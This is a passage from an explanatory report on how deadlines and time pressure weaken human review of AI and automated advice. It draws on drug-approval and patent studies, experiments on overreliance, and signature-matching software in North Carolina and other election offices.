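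The experiment is also relevant to the county's choice between leaving most envelopes untouched and giving each one 56 seconds. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If it had 27 lookups for nine drafts, three lookups on each would catch 48% of the errors, while nine lookups on each of three drafts would catch a third. Spreading the lookups works better here because the reviewer was fairly good at guessing where to look first. This may not hold for signatures, where 56 seconds could be too short even to open the older examples in the voter's file.

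### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Regulators worked under tight deadlines long before AI, and researchers have studied what happened to the quality of their decisions. The best-known case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Under a 1992 law, companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency aims to review applications for priority drugs within six months and others within twelve, later reduced to ten. It had to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars.

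The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law set these deadlines, there was no such peak at six months.

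Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines also made the decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because safety withdrawals are rare.

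The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes and published its own. By its count, companies had withdrawn 5 of 88 deadline drugs (5.7%) for safety reasons, against 6 of 226 others (2.7%). New boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, had followed for 11.4% of the deadline drugs and 8.4% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The withdrawal figures give an odds ratio of about 2.2, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.4, which is compatible with both no effect and the original study's 5.5.

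KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter conceded he had missed four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". In his corrected figures, 15% of the deadline drugs had either a boxed warning or a withdrawal, against 5% of the comparison group, up from 14% and 3% in the original figures. The FDA's lists also give 15% for the deadline drugs (13 of 88). The two sides disagree about the comparison group, for which the FDA's lists give 10% (23 of 226), twice Carpenter's rate.

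The later study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and accounted for each drug's novelty, the disease it treats and the company's experience. It put the odds ratio at 6.9 for withdrawals and 3.3 for boxed warnings. The withdrawal estimate is again very imprecise, with an interval from about 1.5 to 32. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two analyses that challenge the original finding, both co-written by the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli. The bunching of approvals is well established. An effect on safety is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

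Carpenter and colleagues suspect that any damage happens in the last stage of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label, including its warnings, and consults outside advisers on difficult drugs. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines also went to advisory committees less often than earlier drugs had, though there is only weak evidence that this drop was larger for drugs approved right at the deadline. The agency also has an incentive to rush, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while a badly written warning may take years to cause visible harm. A human check of AI output usually comes at the end of the process too, after earlier delays have used up the spare time.

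### Hard cases or hurried reviews

The deadline may not be to blame for the problems with these drugs. Difficult cases take longest, so more of them reach the deadline, and those drugs might have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing similar drugs, but they could compare only what the data recorded, which doesn't include a reviewer's private doubts. However, the FDA's lists show that the comparison group also includes many slow approvals, such as Duract, a painkiller that went through three rounds of review over more than two years and that its maker withdrew within a year of its release. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, drugs like this should have made the comparison group look bad too.

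Cohen and colleagues used a better test, comparing drugs by the month in which they were approved. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. The researchers found no formal year-end target at any of these regulators, and think that staff wanted to finish outstanding work before the year ended. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the number was higher in years when December had especially many approvals.

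Cohen and colleagues found that the December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which suggests that regulators were not saving hard cases for the end of the year. American drugs whose normal review period would have ended in December, whenever the approval actually came, had no more adverse effects than other drugs. This makes it unlikely that companies were timing risky applications for the December rush. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs collect more of them, but the American results held after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug.

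The strongest evidence against the objection comes from patent examiners. The patent office assigns applications within a technical field more or less at random, so it does not usually choose which examiner gets a hard case. It also cuts an examiner's time per application at each promotion. An examiner of AI inventions gets about 45 hours per application in the lowest grade studied and 23 in the highest. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow the same examiners from one grade to the next.

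As their hours fell by about half, examiners granted a share of applications that was 9 to 19 percentage points higher. They also appear to have searched less. The examiner's share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent, as opposed to the applicant's, fell by about four percentage points. Examiners relied less on the objection that an invention is obvious, which takes the most time to establish because they have to piece it together from several documents. Owners were less likely to pay to renew the patents these examiners granted after promotion, which suggests some of the extra patents had little value.

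Besides changing the hours allowed for review, promotion to the highest grades gives examiners the right to sign off their own work, so they may have become lenient because nobody was checking them. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that grants also rose after earlier promotions, which left formal supervision unchanged. Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern either, because examiners who stayed in one grade long enough began to grant less. The researchers cannot rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks. Still, a shortage of time is the most convincing explanation for why the kind of objection that takes longest to make declined most.

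Neither agency used AI in the decisions studied, so the size of these effects does not carry over. A patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, and an election worker perhaps three minutes on a signature. AI might even have helped the examiners by doing some of the searching they no longer had time for. The general pattern does carry over, though. The officials kept up with their targets and did less of the work whose absence was hard to notice. Finishing everything by the deadline therefore does not show that an office had enough time for review.

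The patent study also suggests that hurried officials will err toward the decision that takes less work. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner gives reasons to refuse, so granting takes less work than refusing, and examiners with fewer hours granted more patents. An AI draft can change which decision takes less work. A judge who receives a drafted refusal can sign it in a minute, but a judge who disagrees with it must write a new order before the flight leaves.

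A shortage of time could lead an election office both to accept signatures it should have questioned and to leave valid ballots uncounted. Accepting a doubtful signature takes one worker a few seconds, while questioning it takes a second worker and a call to the voter, so hurried staff will probably accept too many. Any envelopes they don't reach by the deadline go uncounted, including those with valid signatures.

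## How time pressure changes what reviewers do with AI advice

The drug regulators and patent examiners had no AI advice when time ran short. A reviewer who has it can save time by accepting the recommendation without checking it, or by ignoring it and going with a first impression. Researchers have tested which of these people do, with conflicting results. The experiments cut short different parts of the work, which explains much of the conflict.

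### How researchers measure reliance

Overreliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, includes mistakes they would have made without any advice. To exclude those, researchers record each person's judgment before showing them the AI's advice, and count only the cases in which wrong advice changes a correct judgment to a wrong one. For example, they would count an election worker who correctly judged that two signatures matched, then changed her mind after the software flagged them as a mismatch.

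When the judgment is a number, researchers can also measure how far it moves. The weight of advice is

(final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40, 1 if she had moved to 70, and negative if she had moved away from the advice, for example to 30. The weight doesn't show whether moving was wise. Going to 55 improved her answer if the true figure is 60, but made it worse if the true figure is 35.

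### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used both kinds of measure with 28 professionals who work with tissue samples. Nearly all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant looked at 20 images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting the cells takes too long.

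The participants first judged all the images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Working alone, they missed the true figure by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. So the AI seems to have offset some of the harm from the time limit.

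Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, good advice corrected an expert who had been wrong. The harmful changes happened equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times each. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

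The 7% is a share of all the judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts accepted a larger share of the wrong advice than that. Nineteen cases on each side are too few to rule out a rise or fall of about four percentage points. The errors varied widely, so the difference in their size could also be chance. Nobody did the second round without AI, so in some of the 38 cases the expert might have changed their answer on a second look anyway.

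There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, and found a statistically significant rise from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This version ignores direction, so an expert who moved from 40 to 30 after seeing AI advice of 70 would still score 0.2, and random changes of mind inflate the scores. But a separate analysis, which predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's, gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the influence of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the influence of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports weights of advice of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, but it appears to analyse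 the same 560 judgments and so adds no independent support.

Experience affected reliance on the AI more than the countdown did. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over fifteen, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. This put the gap between the least and most experienced at 0.18, although only two participants were in the lowest band. The more experienced participants may also have rejected good advice. The experts felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and those who felt surest while using it also tended to rely on it most. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an AI-assisted decision, since the reviewer may be confident because the AI agreed with her.

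### Advice shown before the puzzle is solved

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online volunteers to play doctors treating sick aliens, a task that anyone could learn. For each alien, the volunteers used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which of several medicines was best. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason each time. Everything needed to check the recommendation was on the screen.

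Some volunteers saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, which is advice-first review. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer, which is judgment-first review. A third group got a random mixture, and a fourth had no AI. Two clocks created time pressure, one counting down the session and one showing a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people adopted.

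In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. These were the results:

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance, advice first** | 41% | 59% |
| **Overreliance, judgment first** | 36% | 44% |
| **Seconds per puzzle, advice first** | 76 | 41 |
| **Seconds per puzzle, judgment first** | 79 | 55 |
| **Accuracy score, advice first** | 0.77 | 0.74 |
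| **Accuracy score, judgment first** | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| **Accuracy score, no AI** | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Under time pressure, the rate of overreliance rose by 18 points when the advice came first and by 8 when it came second. Part of the rise could be coincidence, since hurried people make more mistakes of their own and some will match the AI's. But that should affect both orders, so the larger rise when the advice came first suggests that seeing it early probably makes hurried people more likely to adopt it.

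The accuracy scores hardly show this, because people who accept more bad advice usually accept more good advice too, and because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. An office that tracked only its average accuracy might see little change as a deadline approached. The increase in overreliance matters much more if the accepted errors are irreversible. In the earlier example of an AI that makes 50 errors in 1,000 items, reviewers would accept about 20 of the errors at 41% overreliance and about 30 at 59%.

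The smaller experiment, with 159 people, had a less clear result. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under pressure kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared, which made the blocks with and without clocks look alike. Practice may explain some of this, since people get faster at puzzles anyway. But if the habit is real, the quiet weeks after a rush are not a good baseline for judging the effect of a deadline, because reviewers may still be hurrying.

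In both experiments, people who overrelied more than most in the first half tended to do so in the second. The exception was the 41 people in the smaller experiment whose first block had no clocks. Their behaviour in that block did not predict what they did in the remaining three. The sample is small, but it suggests that a trial in a quiet month may not reveal which reviewers will accept everything when the office is busy. Personality questionnaires were not much help in predicting who would overrely either.

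Even under time pressure, the half of the volunteers who overrelied less were more accurate than the AI alone. The other half were no more accurate than the AI when hurried, whether they saw its advice before or after giving their own answer. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this second group scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Swaroop and colleagues found these patterns only by exploring the data afterwards, so they need a separate test.

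### Which step the time limit cuts short

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. Participants judged spatial patterns and estimated numbers of objects, always answering alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers limited the time for the first answer separately from the time for reconsidering it. Less time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. With less time to reconsider, people usually kept their first answer.

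These results are compatible with those from the alien puzzles. In both cases, people under time pressure do whatever is quickest, which depends on whether they see the advice before or after answering. If they see it before, the quickest option is to accept it. If they have already answered, the quickest option is to keep their answer, because weighing the advice takes time.

A shorter first look can still increase reliance indirectly, by leaving people unsure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this with a task much like checking signatures. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered, saw the result from a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again with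 no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second one, partly because hurried first answers were worse and so differed from the system's verdict more often. Participants also switched more often when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had said they were definitely right.

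Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look, but found no significant increase. The test was weak because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing the system's verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting value after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look, a difference in the predicted direction.

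Participants could not check the system's advice because the photographs were gone. People working alone were right only 65% of the time, so deferring to a system that was right 92% of the time was sensible, and may not count as automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use. Participants deferred too little. Their final answers were 79% accurate, well below the system's 92%, because they overruled it when it was right as well as accepting its mistakes.

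The order of work also made a difference in luggage screening. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) discusses research in which Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. The shorter time led to worse decisions among people who had no advice and people who got advice before the inspection, but not among people who got it afterward. In the alien puzzles, advice protected accuracy about equally well in either order. A likely reason is that the reasoning there was laid out in rules that people could follow quickly, while a bag has to be searched.

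### When advice is hard to check

Time pressure matters less if nobody could have checked the advice even with more time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get this right about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers chose examples so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own.

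Participants normally earned a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to get the bonus. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. Taking more care can't help much when people have so little evidence to work with. A public body should not expect the threat of penalties to help much if it gives reviewers only a summary and no source to check it against.

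The 30-second limit lowered accuracy slightly. People took about 30 seconds in the other conditions, so the limit should not have forced anyone to hurry, but with a clock on the screen they finished in about 20. One participant admitted to just going along with the AI whenever the clock was running.

Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but their figures only partly support this. They measured how often people used good advice to correct a mistake and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. If people had simply followed the AI more, they would have corrected more of their mistakes. But among participants who saw an explanation written by a chatbot, time pressure significantly reduced both rates, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The explanations could not help them tell the difference, since the chatbot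 could have written an equally fluent reason for the opposite answer. Participants who saw explanations did use advice better when there was no time or money pressure, but that benefit disappeared under pressure.

The effect of following the AI more also depends on how reliable the AI is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. With an unreliable aid, complying more made results worse. Even when complying more with a good system improves average results, reviewers will usually catch fewer of its rare errors, which is a problem for an office that relies on them to do so.

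In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

Researchers can sometimes observe directly that people are skipping checks. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, made participants uncover each X-ray image piece by piece with a mouse, which recorded how much of it they had inspected before deciding. In related work on medical X-rays that Hua and colleagues cite, people searched less of the image when they had both an automated aid and little time. The aid was reliable enough to protect their overall performance, so a manager who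 looked only at results would not have known that they were searching less.

### Feeling less responsible

When experimenters can't score a decision as right or wrong, time pressure may show up in people's attitudes before it shows up in their choices. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, when attacking might kill civilians and holding back might lead to the deaths of allies. In some trials, an AI recommended what to do. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

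Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked, although they had expected people to rely on the AI when hurried and to decide differently as a result. Ratings of responsibility did fall, from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with a 15-second limit to 71 with a 4-second limit. The fall under time pressure was largest for the moral dilemmas.

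The experiment does not settle whether people overrelied on the AI, because the researchers counted attacks rather than how often people followed a recommendation. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in that count. Participants felt only slightly less responsible, and still felt mostly responsible. But the decline is worrying for an official whose signature is supposed to mean personal responsibility for a refusal.

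### From seconds to hours

Most of these experiments gave people seconds per item, while a caseworker or judge usually has hours and can reread a passage or ask a colleague. The experiment closest to their work is in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The researchers gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision, some less relevant or trustworthy than others. Participants had to reach a decision and justify it in an essay, which the researchers scored mainly on the arguments it drew from the documents.

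Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Fu, who wrote about the research for the University of Chicago, says people in pilot tests took about 20 minutes on average, so 10 was too short and 30 was ample. Some participants had a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone did better. They also remembered the documents better. The extra time substantially improved the work of people who began alone but did little for those who started with the chatbot. Fu reports that people who had the chatbot from the start added hardly any arguments of their own when they had more time, and went back to the documents less once they were writing.

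Allowing more time may not fix a hurried review. If a caseworker has read the AI's summary first, an extra hour may help much less than it would have if she had started with the transcript. She may not notice the difference. Participants in every group rated their own critical thinking almost the same, regardless of how well they had done.

The experiment also gives a reason to use AI when time is very short, because people given ten minutes reasoned better with a chatbot than without one. But Zhi and colleagues tested how well people argued from documents, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes. A well-argued asylum refusal can still rest on a date that the AI's summary got wrong.

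Another 2026 study, *Looks Fine to Me*, suggests that similar habits appear in ordinary work with AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Participants said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. Some deliberately chose not to check, while others did not notice at the time that their checking had lapsed. They could also stay busy with the AI without thinking about its output, so a long record of clicks and prompts does not prove that someone reviewed the work. These are self-reports, so they show what can happen but not how often.

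Signature checking is the official task most like the short experiments. It takes minutes at most, and the worker compares two images, as the face-matching volunteers did. Staff at a county like Washoe also know the software's result before they begin, because they receive only the signatures it could not match. That resembles the advice-first condition, in which time pressure had the largest effect on the alien puzzles. But election staff can keep both signatures in view, and in Washoe two of them must find clear differences before the office questions a ballot. The experiments tested people working alone, so they don't measure how much a second reviewer would help.

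Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Officials are in the same position. An extra half-hour on one asylum file leaves half an hour less for the others, so a caseworker has a defensible reason to accept a summary that looks fine. Hua and colleagues cite research in which one overall time limit did more harm than a limit on each item, and suggest that overall limits are more common in real identity checks. If so, experiments that put a countdown on each item may understate the effect of a deadline that covers a whole caseload.

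Officials also differ from volunteers in ways that could make them more careful. They know their subject, may have to defend the decision in court, and can do serious harm if they are wrong. The pathologists' results suggest that experience reduces reliance on AI, but the countdown still increased it in a group of mostly veterans. Hurried officials will probably rely more on advice they see before forming their own view. How much more is unknown, because nobody in these experiments was deciding a real case, so a figure such as 59% is not a reliable basis for planning an office's staffing.

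## Checking signatures before an election is certified

Certification is largely a formality, so any effect AI has on who wins comes earlier, when officials decide which ballots to count or whether a candidate has collected enough signatures to appear on the ballot. Both decisions can require checking thousands of signatures in only a few days, so some election offices and law firms use software for the first pass.

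### From the envelope to the count

Signature software passes envelopes that score above a threshold and refers the rest to staff. In San Bernardino County, a sorting machine reads the barcode that identifies the voter and takes an image of the signature for the software to score. The registrar of voters, who runs the county's elections, sets the threshold. According to the registrar, when an envelope falls short, it takes three trained staff to find a mismatch.

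The county then has to notify the voter. In California, the notice includes a form, as the Secretary of State's *What Is Ballot Curing?* describes. If the voter signs and returns the form by the deadline and the new signature matches the record, officials count the ballot. Otherwise they reject it.

Counties can check signatures without software. LAist reports that Los Angeles County scans its envelopes with a device that compares signatures, while neighbouring Orange County relies entirely on trained staff. In the 2024 general election, Los Angeles County rejected about 21,300 mail ballots and Orange County about 13,600, according to the Long Beach Post. These totals include ballots that arrived late or had no signature, so they don't show whether the software makes a difference.

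Rejected signatures can outnumber the votes separating two candidates. In November 2022, Orange County rejected more than 8,500 signatures, and 78 votes decided a city council race in Anaheim, one of its cities, according to a document on the website of the California Senate Elections Committee.

### A trial in North Carolina

North Carolina doesn't normally compare signatures. It asks people who vote by mail for two witnesses and a copy of their photo identification. But a 2023 state law required ten counties to try signature software on the mail ballots from the March 2024 primary. Brinson Bell (2024), the director of the state board of elections, wrote in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* that the trial was for evaluation only and could not affect whether any ballot counted. The scanners didn't arrive until June, after the primary was over.

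The state board chose one sensitivity setting for the signature-matching software in all ten counties. If the software matched the signature on the envelope to the one on file, nobody checked it again. If it didn't, the members of the county's election board compared the signatures themselves and voted on them in an open meeting. They had to presume that the voter had signed. To reject a signature, they had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed in several significant and obvious ways from every example on file, and that nothing innocent, such as age, illness or haste, could explain the differences.

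The software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, or 10.7%. After the manual review, six still failed, according to Carolina Public Press, a local news organisation citing Brinson Bell's final report to the legislature. The reviewers therefore overturned 233 of the 239 failed matches, or about 97%.

That figure overstates how often the software was wrong. A flag meant only that the software could not confirm a match, and the rules required reviewers to accept anything they could reasonably explain. Still, many of the flags had causes unrelated to fraud. Most signatures on file came from the offices that issue driving licences, where people sign an electronic pad with a stylus. Brinson Bell warned that these images could look pixelated or lose part of the signature. The software had trouble comparing them with ink signatures, and it sometimes failed a valid signature because the handwriting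 strayed outside the signature box.

In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 ballots, and staff were satisfied that all but one of the signatures matched. The flagged voters' average age was 67. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said that staff could still see similarities but that the writing was "just shakier or more sideways". The average age is hard to interpret without the figure for all the county's mail voters, who may also have been older than the electorate as a whole. But shaky handwriting is a plausible cause of the flags, and an office that rejected ballots based on the software's flags alone would probably reject older people's ballots more often.

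The work took 80 staff hours in Durham County, the largest in the trial, and an hour or two in the smaller counties of Bertie and Cherokee. The trial cost more than $450,000, mostly for equipment. Jay DeLancy, who runs the Voter Integrity Project and had urged lawmakers in 2018 to fund signature software, changed his mind after reading the results and now thinks the software won't work for elections. The director in Halifax County was more positive, but wanted a lot more testing before the state adopted it statewide.

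The reviewers in this trial had no certification date to meet and no voters to telephone, and nobody's ballot depended on their decisions. Their results suggest that careful people can clear nearly all of the software's false alarms, but don't show that tired people would do as well two days before a deadline. A reviewer who finds that 39 flags out of 40 are harmless might also start clearing them by habit and miss the one that isn't.

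Nobody reviewed the 1,996 signatures that the software matched in the trial, so the results can't show how many of them were false.

### Less time to fix and count ballots

While the state was considering these results, its legislature gave counties less time to finish. Voters could previously fix a problem with a mail ballot until 5 p.m. on the day before the canvass, nine days after the election. A law passed over the governor's veto in December 2024 moved the deadline to noon on the third business day after the election, which is Friday for a Tuesday election, as Ballotpedia reported. By the end of that Friday, counties also had to count their mail ballots and provisional ballots, which people cast when officials cannot immediately confirm that they are eligible.

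The state's election professionals, who would have to do this work, objected before the final vote. In a letter to legislators, their association, NCADE (2024), called the three-day limit for provisional ballots "logistically impossible without sacrificing accuracy and compliance with election law". Experience largely supported this objection, although organisations often say the same about new deadlines. Carolina Public Press later described the task as nearly impossible, particularly for staff in larger counties.

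In August 2026, the North Carolina General Assembly restored some of the time. *An Act to Make Various Changes to the Election Laws* (2026) gives voters until noon on the fifth business day to fix a problem, and counties until 5 p.m. that day to finish counting. The law is now in force and applied to the November 2026 election, when both deadlines fell on Tuesday 10 November.

The new timetable has a gap at the end. A county must notify a voter by the close of business on the day after it reviews the ballot. If it found a problem on Monday 9 November, it could lawfully send the notice on Tuesday afternoon, after the noon deadline.

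The date mattered because the races were close. *Tight North Carolina congressional races could hinge on a handful of provisional ballots* (Hausmann, 2026) reported that Tuesday that officials had until the end of the day to decide which provisional ballots counted. *Foxx's reelection fate may come down to nearly 3,000 provisional ballots* (Craver) reported 3,004 such ballots in the ten counties wholly or partly in the district of Virginia Foxx, a Republican member of Congress. More than half came from Guilford County, only part of which is in her district.

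The 2026 act does not introduce signature matching, although BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises a bill that would have run a second ten-county trial in that year's primary. If lawmakers adopt signature matching, the comparisons will have to fit into the same few days. Main told Carolina Public Press that election day was already 15 or 16 hours long without it. The 80 hours in Durham were also for a primary in which the whole state cast only 27,872 mail ballots, according to *Update on 2024 Elections* (Brinson Bell, 2024).

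### Why many rejected signatures may be genuine

Suppose staff reject an envelope after following every step. How likely is it that someone other than the voter signed it? The answer depends on how accurate the staff are, but also on how rare false signatures are to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

P(genuine | rejected) = P(rejected | genuine) × P(genuine) / P(rejected)

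The share of rejected signatures that are genuine is the number of genuine signatures rejected divided by the total number rejected. If almost every signature is genuine, even a tiny error rate on genuine signatures can cause more of them to be rejected than false ones.

Take 100,000 envelopes, of which one in 1,000 has a false signature. The software refers 10% of the genuine signatures to staff and 90% of the false ones. Staff then question 2% of the genuine signatures they see and 80% of the false ones. Half of the genuine voters they contact reply in time, and none of the false signatures survives this step. These rates are invented, except that the 10% is close to what happened in North Carolina. The numbers at each stage are:

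| | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Envelopes received** | 99,900 | 100 |
| **Referred to staff** | 9,990 | 90 |
| **Questioned by staff** | 200 | 72 |
| **Rejected after the cure period** | 100 | 72 |

Staff who correctly accept 98% of genuine signatures still question nearly three genuine signatures for every false one. The cure period corrects half of these mistakes, but 58% of the ballots finally rejected are valid. If the cure period were shorter and only a quarter of the genuine voters questioned replied in time, the county would reject 150 valid ballots, which would be 68% of all rejected ballots.

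*Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024) applies the same reasoning to American elections, using earlier research on how well people judge handwriting. It concludes that election workers are more likely to wrongly reject a valid ballot than to correctly reject an invalid one.

This depends heavily on how rare false signatures are. With the rates in the table, most of the rejections would be correct if more than about one envelope in 700 had a false signature. At one in 100, only 12% of the rejected ballots would be valid. Nobody knows the true rate, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary vote. A false signature isn't always a crime, since people who live together sometimes sign and return each other's envelopes by accident.

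The North Carolina results are consistent with the argument, but the reviewers rejected only six signatures, which is a very small sample. If one envelope in 1,000 was false there too, the trial would have included about two false envelopes. Even if the reviewers had caught both, the other four signatures they rejected would have been genuine.

Election workers may already allow for this problem. *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* also reports signs that workers learn from past mistakes to reject fewer signatures. It describes their discretion as an unexpected protection for eligible voters, but says it can conflict with democratic norms. A new system could remove some of that protection if workers trusted its score over their own experience.

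### Envelopes that no person examines

In the same example, 28 of the 100 false signatures get through. Staff review 18 of them and wrongly accept them. The software passes the other ten, which only an audit of accepted envelopes could catch. Once the ballots are out of their envelopes, neither a recount nor an audit of the vote totals can find any of the 28.

The share of envelopes accepted without human review depends mostly on the software's threshold for matching signatures. The document on the California Senate Elections Committee's website criticizes the lack of regulation of this technology. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, the machine typically accepts only 20% to 25% of envelopes, according to Hill in *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?*, and teams with members from both parties check the other 75% to 80%. In the North Carolina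 trial, the software accepted 89%, leaving about 11% for people to check. The two places used different equipment and different signatures, so the gap doesn't show which system is better.

Clark County's caution creates a lot of work for staff. Its two machines can each process about 18,000 signatures an hour. If both ran at full speed for an hour, staff would have at least 27,000 envelopes to check by hand. The county says the machine accepts more envelopes when voters send in updated signatures. Collecting updated signatures is a better way to reduce the work than lowering the threshold, since a recent signature also makes the comparison more reliable.

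The only way to find out how often an office accepts false signatures is to recheck signatures it accepted. Auditors in Washington State did this for the 2020 general election, although they were checking county employees' decisions, not software's. The State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) describes a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures from accepted and rejected ballots in 16 counties. The auditors agreed with the vast majority of the counties' decisions.

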